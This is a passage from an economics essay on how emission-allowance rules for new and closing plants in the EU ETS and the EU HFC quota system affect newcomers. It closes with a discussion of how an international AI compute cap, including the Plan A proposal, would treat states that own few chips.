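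The number of allowances an owner could move depended on the new plant's capacity relative to the old one's. An owner who replaced 600 megawatts with 400 kept two-thirds of the old allocation. One who replaced 600 megawatts with 800 kept all of it and could claim an ordinary new entrant award for the extra 200. This gave owners a reason to rebuild at full size even if demand had fallen.

The new plant could belong to another company if the two owners had a contract. A company could also keep a closed plant's allocation without building anything if another of its German plants took over the production. The company had to prove the extra output every year, and the authorities reduced the allocation if it fell short.

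Under the law, coal-fired stations more than 30 years old that failed an efficiency test would also lose allowances equal to 15% of their past emissions from 2008. The owner of a station burning lignite, a soft and carbon-rich coal, could avoid the cut by replacing the station within two years.

### How far a transfer softens the closure penalty

The coal-fired station from the earlier examples generates 2 million megawatt-hours a year, spends €25 per megawatt-hour on fuel and receives 2 million free allowances worth €20 each. Its owner is about to build a gas-fired station of the same size and output, which would qualify for 730,000 allowances a year under the German benchmark.

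An owner who runs both stations receives 2.73 million allowances a year. Without a transfer rule, closing the old coal station leaves only the new station's 730,000. With a transfer, the new station receives the old one's 2 million in place of its own 730,000, so the closure reduces the owner's allocation by 730,000 allowances a year instead of 2 million.

Ellerman's result is that a transfer rule reduces the closure penalty only by the difference between the old plant's allocation and the new plant's free award. Here the difference is 1.27 million allowances, worth €25.4 million a year. With the transfer, the owner keeps the coal station open if the electricity price is at least €37.70, compared with the earlier thresholds of €25 with forfeiture and €45 with no closure rule. If the new station burns coal, its free award is 1.5 million allowances and the threshold falls to €30.

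For the first four years, the transfer also removed the German rules' bias towards replacing old stations with coal-fired ones. The new station received the old one's 2 million allowances whatever fuel it burned, so a gas-fired station would have 1.27 million to sell each year and a coal-fired one 500,000. The bias returned for the next 14 years, because the allocation then depended on the new station's own emissions.

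An owner who wanted to close a plant without replacing it gained nothing from the rule unless another company's new plant could take over the allocation.

### The advantage of owning an old plant

A newcomer that built the same gas-fired station would receive 730,000 allowances a year, while a company with an old coal station to close would receive 2 million. Ellerman argued that this need not affect who builds. The newcomer could contract with the owner of a closing plant, paying at most the value of the extra 1.27 million allowances. The company with both plants could sell those extra allowances to another builder, so it gives up that income if it uses them itself.

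That argument assumes that owners of closing plants and builders of new ones can easily find each other. If they cannot, a company whose old station is about to close can collect the extra allowances only by building the replacement itself. Building is then worth €25.4 million a year more to that company than to a newcomer.

Such contracts were awkward in Germany because a newcomer's most likely partner was also a competitor. Four companies held 88% of the country's generating capacity, according to the Court of First Instance's *EnBW Energie Baden-Württemberg AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2007). *Discrimination against Newcomers*, by Bode, Hübl and colleagues, describes the transfer rule as a central element of the German law, intended to encourage the replacement of high-emission plants.

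The rule also divided the established companies. EnBW, the third largest, complained to the European Commission in June 2004 that the rule favoured RWE, the largest. RWE generated 58% of its electricity in lignite- or oil-fired stations and 16% in nuclear ones, while EnBW's shares were 29% and 37%. A nuclear station emits no carbon dioxide, so it had no allowances to transfer. Germany offered a separate 1.5 million allowances a year for nuclear closures, and EnBW had to share these with E.ON.

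EnBW objected that RWE could sell the allowances its cleaner new stations did not need. The Court of First Instance also noted that replacement stations were not subject to the limit of 750 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour that applied to other new stations. A new lignite station emitting 900 grams per kilowatt-hour could therefore have all its emissions covered by allowances after the first four years if it replaced an old station, but not if a newcomer built it.

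The court dismissed the case as inadmissible in April 2007 without deciding whether the rule was unfair. By August Germany had largely abandoned the rule. The Bundestag's *ZuG 2012* (2007), the allocation law for Phase II, has no separate section on replacement plants. According to gesetze.legal's *§ 8 ZuG 2012*, the general formula for plants that started up in 2003–2007 multiplied their capacity by a standard rate of use and an emission benchmark.

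Åhman and colleagues considered a wider version, in which the owner of a closed plant could sell its leftover allowances to any plant in the same country. If there were few buyers, new plants might get the allowances below the market price. But the authorities would have to decide whether the buyer must use them at a particular plant, and such detailed supervision could undermine the market.

### The ten-year rule on a timeline

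The ten-year rule would have avoided the need to pair old plants with new ones. Each year's allocation would depend on what a plant did about ten years earlier, whether or not it was still open. New plants would receive a standard award for their first ten years, preferably based on capacity, a standard rate of use and a common European benchmark.

The table uses the dates from Åhman and colleagues' example and adds a closing plant whose output is steady until the end of 2006.

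| Allocation year | Plant that keeps running | Plant that closes at the end of 2006 | Plant that opens in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | Average of 2000–2002 | Full allocation | Standard award |
| 2012 | Average of 2001–2003 | Full allocation | Standard award |
| 2015 | Average of 2004–2006 | Full allocation | Activity in 2005 |
| 2016 | Average of 2005–2007 | Two-thirds | Activity in 2006 |
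| 2017 | Average of 2006–2008 | One-third | Activity in 2007 |
| 2018 | Average of 2007–2009 | None | Activity in 2008 |

In the third column, the owner of a closed plant receives full allowances for nine years after closure, then two-thirds of a year's allowances in the tenth year and one-third in the eleventh, for a total of ten years' worth. Owners of closed plants therefore do not collect allowances forever, as critics had complained they would. Owners also do not have to meet a production threshold, because a plant that halves its output receives half as many allowances a decade later.

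The rule does less about new plants, which would still receive free allowances, so the incentive to build too many would remain. Åhman and colleagues argued that the best reason for giving new plants free allowances disappears once owners no longer lose allowances by closing old ones, but they kept the practice, partly because every government wanted it.

### How much a ten-year delay is worth

The delay works through discounting, the practice of valuing future income below present income. If allowances will cost P in ten years and a firm discounts at a yearly rate r, a free allowance due then has a present value of

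P / (1 + r)^10

This is 39% of P at a discount rate of 10% a year. Åhman and colleagues concluded that the delay would cut the incentive created by updating by about 60%, which is correct at that rate. They gave no figures for lower rates, at which the delay would reduce the incentive much less.

They also mentioned an American model rule for nitrogen oxides with a four-year delay. The table compares the two delays. The last column shows what emitting a tonne costs a firm if allowances stay at €20 and each tonne emitted today earns one free allowance ten years later.

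| Discount rate | Value kept after 4 years | Value kept after 10 years | Net cost of emitting a tonne with the 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 39% | €12.29 |
| 5% | 82% | 61% | €7.72 |
| 3% | 89% | 74% | €5.12 |

Under the ten-year rule, a firm faces little more than three-fifths of the carbon price at a 10% discount rate and about a quarter at 3%, so Åhman and colleagues were too optimistic in expecting the rule to affect current incentives "slightly or not at all". If the allocation followed output instead of emissions, a firm would keep the full incentive to emit less per unit of output, but the delayed allowances would still subsidise production.

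Expected prices matter as much as the discount rate. If the allowance price rises by 5% a year and the firm discounts at 10%, the delayed allowance keeps 63% of its value. If the price rises as fast as the discount rate, the delay has no effect on its value. Doubt about future policy lowers the value of a delayed allowance. Most power stations lost their free allowances in 2013, so extra emissions in 2005 would have earned them no free allowances in 2015.

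#### Long-lived and short-lived equipment

The discount is the same for a power station that lasts 40 years and a machine that lasts five, because the rule grants allowances for past activity even after the equipment has gone. But a company that finances long-lived plants at 3% or 5% will give the delayed allowances considerable weight, and they would influence its decisions for decades.

If a machine lasts five years, the standard award for new plants matters more than the allowances based on past activity. If each replacement counts as new, its owner receives the standard award for the machine's whole life. The allowances based on its activity arrive only after the owner has scrapped it, and by then they reflect equipment two generations old.

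Ten years is also a poor basis for compensation, because plants lose value at different rates. Åhman and colleagues put the depreciation of emitting plants at between 3% and 15% a year, which leaves a plant with 74% of its value after ten years at the low rate and 20% at the high rate. A decade of allowances after closure may be reasonable for the owner of a plant that depreciates slowly, but the owner of one that depreciates quickly would receive many of them for an investment that would have lost most of its value even without the closure.

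They suggested a second ten-year rule to deal with this, under which governments would gradually replace free allocation with auctions over ten years.

### Why governments outbid each other

Neither the transfer rules nor the ten-year rule stops a government from using allowances to attract plants from neighbouring countries. In the four-plant comparison by Åhman and colleagues, a new wind farm costs €41 per megawatt-hour and a new gas-fired station €46. Suppose a company can build the wind farm in a country that gives new plants no allowances, or the gas station in a neighbouring country that gives it allowances worth €7 per megawatt-hour. The allowances cut the gas station's cost to €39, so the company builds it there. The first country loses the investment, and its government has a reason to match the neighbour's allowances.

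Neuhoff and colleagues used a two-country model to show how such a policy affects a neighbour. Their example is updating, which rewards firms for each tonne they emit. They gave no numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. Countries A and B must each cut 10 million tonnes, and each million tonnes cut raises the cost of cutting another tonne by €2. The allowance price is then €20. A country that adopts updating gives its firms future allowances worth €8 for each tonne they emit today.

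| Countries with updating | Allowance price | Cuts in A (million tonnes) | Cuts in B (million tonnes) | Net cost of emitting a tonne in A | Net cost of emitting a tonne in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €20 | 10 | 10 | €20 | €20 |
| Only B | €24 | 12 | 8 | €24 | €16 |
| Both | €28 | 10 | 10 | €20 | €20 |

When only B adopts updating, its firms cut emissions less and buy 2 million allowances from A. Total emissions stay at the cap, but the allowance price rises to €24 and firms in A have to make more expensive cuts. A spends €44 million more on cutting emissions, while B saves €36 million, so the same total reduction costs €8 million more.

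B pays A €48 million for the allowances and ends up €12 million worse off on its carbon bill, while A is €4 million better off. But B's industry now has a lower carbon cost than A's, €16 a tonne against €24, which helps B keep production, jobs and tax revenue. A government that cares more about those than about the carbon bill will adopt the policy. A can then bring its own firms' cost back down to €20 by doing the same, and after that neither country has an advantage.

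In this simple version, the joint loss disappears once both countries adopt updating, because they again share the cuts equally. The loss would remain if both adopted entrant awards and closure rules, because they would pay for surplus new plants and for old ones that should have closed, without gaining production from each other.

A simulation by Neuhoff and colleagues suggests that much of the gain from such policies comes from neighbours. They assumed that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands used updating while other European countries auctioned their allowances, with the price fixed at €20. When all electricity earned the same number of allowances, emissions in 2008–2012 were about 13 million tonnes higher in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands together than if every country had auctioned, but only 1 million tonnes higher in Europe as a whole. Most of the increase probably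 came from electricity generation that had moved from other countries. When coal earned more allowances than gas, emissions rose by about 45 million tonnes in the three together and by less than half that in Europe as a whole.

Differences in allocation rules were a particular concern for the Nordic countries because they share an electricity market. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* compared the free allowances that two hypothetical energy plants would receive in different member states. The yearly value of these allowances was comparable to the fixed investment cost of a new plant, and differences between countries could significantly distort competition. The study's preferred solution was for the Nordic countries to give new energy plants no free allowances and change their closure rules to match, with common Nordic benchmarks as the second choice.

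### What changed in 2013

Åhman and colleagues wanted the EU to require every country to let owners keep their allowances after closing a plant. The common rule the EU adopted from 2013 instead required owners to forfeit them.

The common rules removed most national differences in the treatment of new and closing plants. A new factory no longer received more allowances because its government used a generous benchmark, assumed long running hours, had a large reserve or promised to buy allowances when the reserve ran out. Sweden and the Netherlands could no longer let owners keep their allowances after closing a plant. The common rules had no equivalent of the German transfer rule, so an owner who replaced a factory lost the old allocation and applied for a new one like anyone else.

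Governments also lost the power to make exceptions. When Germany tried to give extra allowances to firms in hardship, the Commission rejected the plan and the EU courts upheld its decision.

A common formula can still suit some industries better than others. *Free allocation in the 3rd EU ETS period* (2014) compared cement with pulp and paper in Britain, Sweden and France, and found that the new procedures worked better for cement, the more uniform product.

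The EU never adopted the ten-year rule. Phase III kept the same base years up to 2020. Phase IV uses a two-year average, a much shorter delay than ten years, which gives firms a much stronger incentive to produce in order to receive allowances.

### Compared with leaving the allocation alone

The alternative to all these repairs is to give new plants no free allowances and let plants that close keep theirs, as the American sulphur dioxide programme did. The table applies each approach to the same old coal station and new gas station, using the German gas benchmark to set the new station's allocation.

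| Approach | Lowest electricity price at which the old coal station stays open | Free allowances for the new gas station, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing given, nothing taken | €45.00 | €0 |
| Forfeiture and entrant awards | €25.00 | €7.30 |
| The same with a transfer to the gas station | €37.70 | €20.00 for four years |
| Ten-year rule, 10% discount rate | €37.29 | €7.30 for ten years |
| Ten-year rule, 3% discount rate | €30.12 | €7.30 for ten years |
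| Common EU rules since 2013, for most power stations | €45.00 | €0 |

At a 10% discount rate, the ten-year rule and a transfer to a gas-fired power station work about equally well for closures. A transfer helps only owners who can link the closure to a new plant. The ten-year rule covers every closure, but it also weakens the carbon price for plants whose owners are not considering closure, because those plants also earn future allowances by running.

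Only the rules in the first and last rows leave both decisions undistorted. For most power stations, the distortion ended in 2013, when their free allocation ended. Factories came under common rules but still had an incentive to stay open.

The main weakness of giving newcomers nothing and taking nothing from plants that close is the inequality it creates between plants over a few decades. Åhman and colleagues warned that an industry would eventually consist of some plants with valuable allocations and others with none, and they doubted that this could last politically. Ending all free allocation on a fixed date would limit the problem without distorting closures, as long as the date did not depend on whether a plant was still open. Until then, newcomers would have to buy what incumbents received free, which could put them at a disadvantage if they find it harder to raise money.

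## Do free allowances for incumbents keep newcomers out?

A newcomer that has to buy allowances pays for something its established rivals received free. Whether this keeps it out of the industry depends partly on what counts as a barrier to entry, a term economists use in two ways.

### Bain's definition and Stigler's

Joe Bain, who introduced the term in the 1950s, defined a barrier to entry broadly as anything that puts potential entrants at a disadvantage to established firms. In 1968 George Stigler proposed a narrower definition, under which a barrier is a cost of producing that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already there do not. The US government reported in a note for the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) that economists probably use Stigler's definition more often, while American courts generally lean towards Bain's.

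*Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) showed that Bain's and Stigler's definitions of a barrier to entry conflict over industries that need a lot of capital. Bain counted the need for capital as a barrier because he found it went together with high profits. Under Stigler's definition, it is not a barrier if incumbents had to raise the capital too.

Bain's and Stigler's definitions of a barrier to entry can also conflict over free allowances. Suppose an old gas-fired station and a new one each use 876,000 allowances a year, at €20 an allowance. The old station's owner receives them free, while the newcomer spends €17.5 million a year on them. This disadvantage is a barrier in Bain's broad sense. Under Stigler's definition, it depends on whether opportunity costs count. Only the newcomer pays cash, but the incumbent gives up the €17.5 million a year it could earn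 by selling its allowances. If that counts as a cost, both firms bear the same cost and there is no barrier.

Bain's 1956 definition of a barrier to entry was stricter than his later one. An incumbent's advantage counted only if it let the incumbent keep prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms. Free allowances meet that test only if they raise the price a newcomer needs or lower the price at which incumbents will sell.

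### The argument and the main objection to it

The case that free allowances keep newcomers out has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Incumbents receive their allowances free.
2. Newcomers have to buy theirs.
3. Newcomers are therefore at a disadvantage in competition.

The first premise, that incumbents get free allowances, was true of almost every European plant in Phases I and II. It has been false for most European power stations since 2013, because old stations have to buy their allowances too. The second premise, that newcomers must buy theirs, was true of the American sulphur dioxide programme. In Europe it was true mainly of plants that were excluded from a reserve or applied after it had run out.

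Even where both premises are true, free allowances for incumbents do not necessarily keep newcomers out. Åhman and colleagues agreed that denying newcomers free allowances discriminates against them in how wealth is distributed, but questioned whether it changes what firms do. If incumbents count their free allowances as an opportunity cost, as in the benchmark case, the market price of electricity also covers the allowances a newcomer has to buy.

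This objection fails if incumbents do not treat using free allowances as a cost. Gagelmann mentioned state-owned firms that keep producing to protect jobs, and utilities whose regulated prices follow average cost. Neuhoff and colleagues added that dominant generators might leave the carbon price out of their electricity prices for fear of a windfall tax. In such a market, a new gas-fired station that emits 0.365 tonnes per megawatt-hour would spend €7.30 per megawatt-hour on allowances and might recover none of it.

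Even when incumbents maximise profit, free allowances can hold newcomers back if a closure rule applies, credit is expensive for new firms, or a few incumbents control the allowance market.

### Closure rules

A closure rule subsidizes incumbents for staying in the market. In the four-plant comparison by Åhman and colleagues, it made an old coal plant look cheaper than a new gas plant that would otherwise have displaced it. The rule is a barrier to entry under either definition, because it makes the incumbent's allowances affect its decisions as well as its wealth.

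A new entrant reserve offsets only part of the subsidy to incumbents. Gagelmann pointed out that reserves and closure rules also increase the need for each other. A closure rule makes it much more important to give new plants free allowances. A government that does so has to withdraw allowances from the plants being replaced, or a firm could receive them twice by rebuilding. Ending the closure rule removes the cause of this barrier to newcomers.

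### Costly credit

Åhman and colleagues thought free allowances could help incumbents even without a closure rule, because lenders set interest rates according to a firm's debts, cash flow and exposure to volatile prices. A firm that receives free allowances needs to borrow less and looks safer to a bank, so a newcomer with the same plant but without them may have to pay a higher interest rate.

By Gagelmann's test, this matters only if the newcomer's extra financing cost exceeds the cost advantage of its plant. In the four-plant comparison without a closure rule, new gas costs €2 per megawatt-hour less than old coal. For a station that costs €600 per kilowatt to build and runs for 6,000 hours a year, each extra percentage point on the yearly cost of capital adds €1 per megawatt-hour. A newcomer that pays two points more than an established utility would therefore lose the whole advantage.

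It is less clear how much of that difference comes from the allowances. The EU ETS lets a firm surrender allowances after the end of the year in which it emits, so a newcomer can pay for many of them out of electricity sales instead of borrowing the price of a lifetime's supply before it opens. Established utilities would also borrow more cheaply than new firms even without emissions trading, so free allowances probably widen an existing gap.

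Free allowances could also help an incumbent win a price war. The incumbent could sell below cost and use the income from its allowances to outlast a newcomer. But Gagelmann noted that an incumbent could count on winning only if the newcomer's credit was limited, since otherwise the newcomer could borrow enough to survive.

Uncertainty about the allowance price can also delay entry. A firm that builds a plant gives up the option of waiting to see what allowances will cost, and having to buy all of them makes that option more valuable. McAfee and Mialon argued that high unrecoverable costs and uncertainty can together keep firms waiting. They called this an "antitrust" barrier, meaning a cost that harms the public by delaying entry. They did not count it as an "economic" barrier in Stigler's sense, because incumbents once paid the unrecoverable costs too. Gagelmann observed that the same uncertainty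 gives the owner of an old plant a reason to keep it available instead of closing it and selling the allowances.

A reserve reduces how much a new firm has to borrow and its exposure to the allowance price. But it doesn't change the difference in interest rates, because a new plant gets the same award whoever owns it. Neuhoff and colleagues noted that existing utilities initiated most new power projects. Much of what the European reserves gave to power stations therefore went to companies that already had free allowances and established credit.

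### Withholding allowances

The third condition is an allowance market in which one or a few incumbents are large enough to influence the price. The economist Robert Hahn analysed this case in 1984. Suppose a dominant firm receives a free allowances and uses e of them itself. P is the market price, and P′ is the amount by which the price rises if the firm keeps one more allowance. The firm does best when

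value to the firm of the last allowance it uses = P − P′(a − e)

A firm that receives more allowances than it uses has a reason to keep some that are worth less to it than the market price, because selling them would lower the price of all the others it sells. If its allocation exactly matches what it would use in a competitive market, it has no allowances to buy or sell, so it has no reason to manipulate the price.

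Suppose an incumbent and a group of newcomers are competing for 60 million allowances. For each side, another allowance is worth €60 at first and €1 less for every million it already holds. In a competitive market, each side would use 30 million and the price would be €30. If the government gives all 60 million to the incumbent, the incumbent does best by selling only 20 million, at €40 each. The newcomers then pay a third more per allowance than in a competitive market and produce less.

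In Hahn's model, the dominant firm wants to make money on allowances. In 1989 Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder considered a dominant firm that also competes with the allowance buyers in the product market. Such a firm can raise its rivals' costs by withholding allowances, which can be worthwhile even if it loses money on the allowances themselves. Gagelmann, who cited their work, expected the danger to be greatest where a few firms account for most of the emissions. The danger also increases when allowances are long-lasting and firms can save as many as they like for later years (unlimited banking), because hoarding is then cheaper.

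Such a strategy was unlikely in the EU ETS because a newcomer could buy from any of thousands of firms across Europe, even in Germany, where four companies dominated electricity generation. The more realistic concern was that too few allowances would be traded in the market's early years. Åhman and colleagues thought it might be hard to convince governments that newcomers would find enough for sale. Neuhoff and colleagues considered this concern a better justification for a reserve than fairness, though hard to establish.

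A reserve lets newcomers get allowances without buying from their competitors, but only until it runs out. It also hands out the allowances for free, although the newcomers' problem is finding someone who will sell to them.

### The American guaranteed sale

Congress addressed the problem of access by having some allowances auctioned, rather than by giving new power plants free ones. The 1990 law on sulphur dioxide withheld about 2.8% of the allowances from existing units. The Environmental Protection Agency auctioned most of these every year, starting in 1993, and returned the proceeds to the units' owners.

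The agency also offered a smaller number of allowances at a fixed price of $1,500, adjusted for inflation. Independent power producers, which built plants to sell electricity wholesale, could get a written guarantee that they could buy at that price. A developer could show the guarantee to a bank as evidence that the plant would have allowances at a known maximum cost.

Hardly anyone needed the guarantee. The average price in the first few auctions was below $200, and the agency ended the fixed-price sales in 1997. The guarantee still had value as insurance against a shortage, although the shortage never came. The annual auctions probably did more for newcomers, because they gave everyone a regular supply and a public price.

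A sale at the market price does not pay firms to build, so it avoids the excess capacity that Ellerman expected from free awards. In the example above, the government could give the incumbent 30 million allowances and auction the rest, and the price would be €30. But a sale would not change any difference in access to credit or remove a closure rule. Auctioning all the allowances would remove both the closure subsidy and the incumbents' free allowances. Åhman and colleagues listed equal opportunity for new entrants among the advantages that economists see in auctions.

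### French factories after 2013

If free allowances protect incumbents, taking some away should expose the weaker ones to competition. The EU took some away from industry in 2013, when common benchmarks replaced national allocations. Marchioro studied how this affected French plants outside the power sector.

She calculated how much each plant's free allocation fell between 2012 and 2013 and compared it with the median for plants in the same activity, such as glass or cement. This gave her 262 plants with large cuts and 255 with smaller cuts or none. All had been in the system since 2005. She followed their emissions from 2005 to 2020 and used a hazard model to estimate each plant's risk of leaving.

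After 2011, when the EU announced the details, plants with large cuts in free allowances reduced their emissions by 10–17% more than the others. About a third of the total reduction came from plants that closed or left the system. Plants with large cuts had about a 70% higher risk of leaving and roughly twice the risk of shutting down completely.

Marchioro reports that being 10% further from its product's benchmark raised a plant's risk by about 5%, although her estimates imply closer to 4%. A large cut more than doubled the risk for plants whose owners had no other plant.

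Marchioro also found that plants with few saved allowances were no more vulnerable to a large cut than plants in general. Saved allowances are as good as cash, so this makes it less likely that the last result arose because small firms lacked the money to buy allowances. Companies with several plants had another advantage, because they could move production to a cleaner one. Marchioro estimated that such shifts offset 30–40% of the emission reductions at the plants with large cuts.

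Across 11 industries, those with larger cuts were also more concentrated in 2020, even after Marchioro took account of their concentration in 2005. She measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all the plants in an industry, which rises when a few plants dominate.

This could mean the departing plants' business went to large incumbents instead of newcomers, but the evidence is weak. Eleven industries are too few to rule out other causes, and Marchioro presented the result as descriptive. She also measured shares of emissions, not sales, so a large newcomer with low emissions would barely affect her results.

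Her main sample excludes newcomers. She counted 355 French plants outside the power sector that entered the system after the first years, and found that they had lower average emissions than incumbents. Some of the 355 may be older plants that the system did not cover at first. The study shows that the benchmarks put pressure on inefficient incumbents, but it cannot show whether free allocation had kept newcomers out before.

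### A reserve with too many newcomers

Many newcomers entered another EU quota system, the one for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. Since 2015 companies have needed a quota to produce or import HFCs. The limit on sales, measured by the gases' warming effect, falls over time and will reach zero by 2050, according to the European Commission.

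According to the European Commission's *Assessing the quota allocation method in accordance with Regulation (EU) No 517/2014* (2017), companies that had reported producing or importing HFCs in 2009–2012 initially received free quotas based on those years. A reserve of 11% went to companies with no such record, which only had to declare how much they needed.

In 2017 there were 78 incumbents and 579 newcomers, 73% more newcomers than in 2015. The newcomers' requests added up to several times the whole EU market. A few companies asked for so little that they received their full request, and nearly all the others received equal amounts.

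The reserve stayed about the same size, so each new applicant left less for the others. In 2015 the average incumbent received roughly 35 times as much quota as the average newcomer, and by 2017 the average newcomer's quota had fallen by about 40%. Newcomers could enter the system easily but had little room to grow.

Free allowances in the EU ETS never attracted applicants on this scale, because a newcomer had to build or enlarge a plant to get them. An HFC importer could apply with little more than a registered company. The Commission had tried to deter speculators by forbidding newcomers to transfer their quotas. But the limit on HFCs pushed up their price, which made a quota valuable even to a company that could not sell the quota itself.

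Dividing the reserve equally among applicants also gave owners a reason to register several companies. If an equal share is 1,000 tonnes, an owner with five companies receives 5,000. The European Commission noticed that some newcomers seemed to have links to each other or to incumbents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* (2019) stopped this by treating companies with the same beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls them, as a single applicant. Later rules also allow only one registered company at each physical address.

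The ownership rule matters less for quotas based on past sales, because splitting a business in two also splits its sales record. The European Commission's *Decision 2023/2432* (2023) set each company's reference values for 2024 without regard to its owners. However, a group that obtained extra reserve quota before 2019 and used it could count the resulting sales in its record. The system recalculates these records every three years, which turns newcomers into incumbents.

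The HFC system also had a thin quota market. Incumbents could transfer their quotas, but most transfers were between major incumbents or involved companies leaving the market, and the Commission saw little willingness to trade with anyone else. Importers of air conditioners and other equipment already filled with HFCs received no quota because the EU lacked data on their past imports. From 2017 they needed authorisations from quota holders, and some complained of high prices and difficulty finding a seller.

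Incumbents probably did not withhold quota to exclude rivals. In 2015 quota holders authorised equipment importers to use 9% of the total quota, and the importers' products contained 7% of the HFCs supplied to the EU. The importers found enough quota overall, but they had to buy it from companies that had received it free.

The EU has since made entry harder. ChemLinked's *EU Unveils New F-Gases Regulation* reported that companies must now pay for their quotas and have three consecutive years of experience in trading chemicals or servicing relevant equipment. The payment applies to incumbents too, and it discourages applications from people who want quotas only because they are free. The experience rule keeps out shell companies, but it also makes genuine new importers wait up to three years, which newcomers in 2015 did not have to do.

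## Newcomer states under an international compute cap

The EU divided its HFC quotas among companies, but an international limit on AI compute would first have to deal with states, most of which own very few AI chips. Whether those states would need quotas at all depends on what the agreement limits.

### What a compute quota could measure

An agreement could limit how many chips a state owns, how many chips factories produce each year, or how many arithmetic operations a single training run (the calculation that produces an AI model) uses.

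Suppose there is a ceiling of 10^25 operations on each training run. One state's runs don't reduce what other states may do, and a newcomer has the same right as an incumbent from its first day, so the ceiling needs no national quotas. States with more chips can still do more training, however. A state with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for compute, could reach the ceiling in about a month at typical efficiency, while a state with a million could carry out a hundred such runs at the same time.

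A cap on the total number of chips works like a cap on carbon emissions. Each chip that one state owns leaves one fewer for the others, so the agreement has to divide the total. A cap on chip production can instead let the market decide who gets the chips, but most will then go to the states and companies that can pay the most, which are largely the incumbents.

The unit used to measure compute also matters. *Compute Forecast*, a projection by the Europe 2031 project, points out that counting compute in gigawatts overstates China's share, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. Quotas set in gigawatts would give China a larger share on paper, and the advantage would become real as its chips became more efficient. The agreement also has to define which chips count. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, described below, consumer chips would initially stay outside the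 cap. But *AI Chip Regulation Is Not a Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the plan might bring them under cap-and-trade if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level.

An American company may own a data centre in Norway. If the agreement counts chips by location, the company's chips use up Norway's quota, and Norway can charge the company for the quota they use. If it counts them by owner, Norway can host as many American chips as it likes without using any quota, but it may have little control over them.

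### What the published proposals limit

Most detailed proposals avoid national quotas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how eight proposals for international AI agreements would verify and enforce their rules. Four, by Al Ramiah et al., Scher et al., Miotti et al., and Aguirre, set a ceiling on training runs. The other four deal with verification and don't specify a ceiling.

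| Proposal | Largest permitted training run (operations) | Highest permitted processing speed (operations per second) | Caps chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | None given | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | No |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | No |

All these ceilings are the same for everyone. The two production caps would make chips scarce, raising the question of who gets them, but the taxonomy has no category for national shares. This may be partly because Koopmanschap and Barten left out proposals that mainly discuss institutions.

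A uniform rule can also limit how owners use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. This rule needs no quotas either, but it would still let companies with many chips use far more compute for that research than companies with few.

### Who has the compute now

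The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The research institute Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, classifies chips by owner instead. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million, or 5.5% of the total, to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

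Europe has little compute but plans to build a lot. Europe 2031 projects that its large AI data centres will draw about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of the 2031 total in France. It also projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach a combined share of around 11%, more than Europe's. An agreement based on 2026 holdings would therefore treat many states as newcomers even though, without it, they would have owned substantial compute by 2031.

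A state's holdings depend on what other states let it buy as well as on how much it wanted to build. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips, an advanced Nvidia model, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If quotas were based on existing stock, Washington could raise or lower China's future quota by granting or refusing export licences.

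### Caps and permits in Plan A

The most developed proposal with national caps is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a story about what governments should do. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect, and they limit how capable new models may be.

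Limits on the quantity of compute come later, as AI and robots make the economy grow extremely fast. The participating countries limit growth in their production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100s, about 250 times the number of advanced AI chips in the world today. Even so, permits are scarce, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

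In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, enforced through cap-and-trade in compute. One of the two figures may refer to production and the other to the growth of the whole economy.

According to Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to their citizens as a dividend. An auction avoids giving free permits to established companies, but it doesn't solve the problem of allocation between states, because each government auctions permits up to its own national cap. The cap itself is a free allocation, and a state with a larger cap has more permits to sell.

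Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes states outside the first deal as observers with hardly any vote. They agree to follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, considers even this a "nice gesture" rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI. The plan also makes AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up. A newcomer would then know how to build an advanced model but would still need compute to train it.

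These promises matter only if the two leading states keep them. *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for leaving disputes to raw power. In one episode, countries ban a training method because a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" considers it unsafe. Newcomers would have little clout, especially if their only compute were in data centres controlled by someone else. Hosting another country's data centres could also be unpopular. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, however good the economics.

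*Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), published the day after Plan A by its lead author, listed international limits on each country's stock or purchases of AI chips as a separate plan that someone still had to work out. Larsen also thought that a version of Plan A that relied mainly on limiting compute might be easier to enforce.

### No obvious baseline

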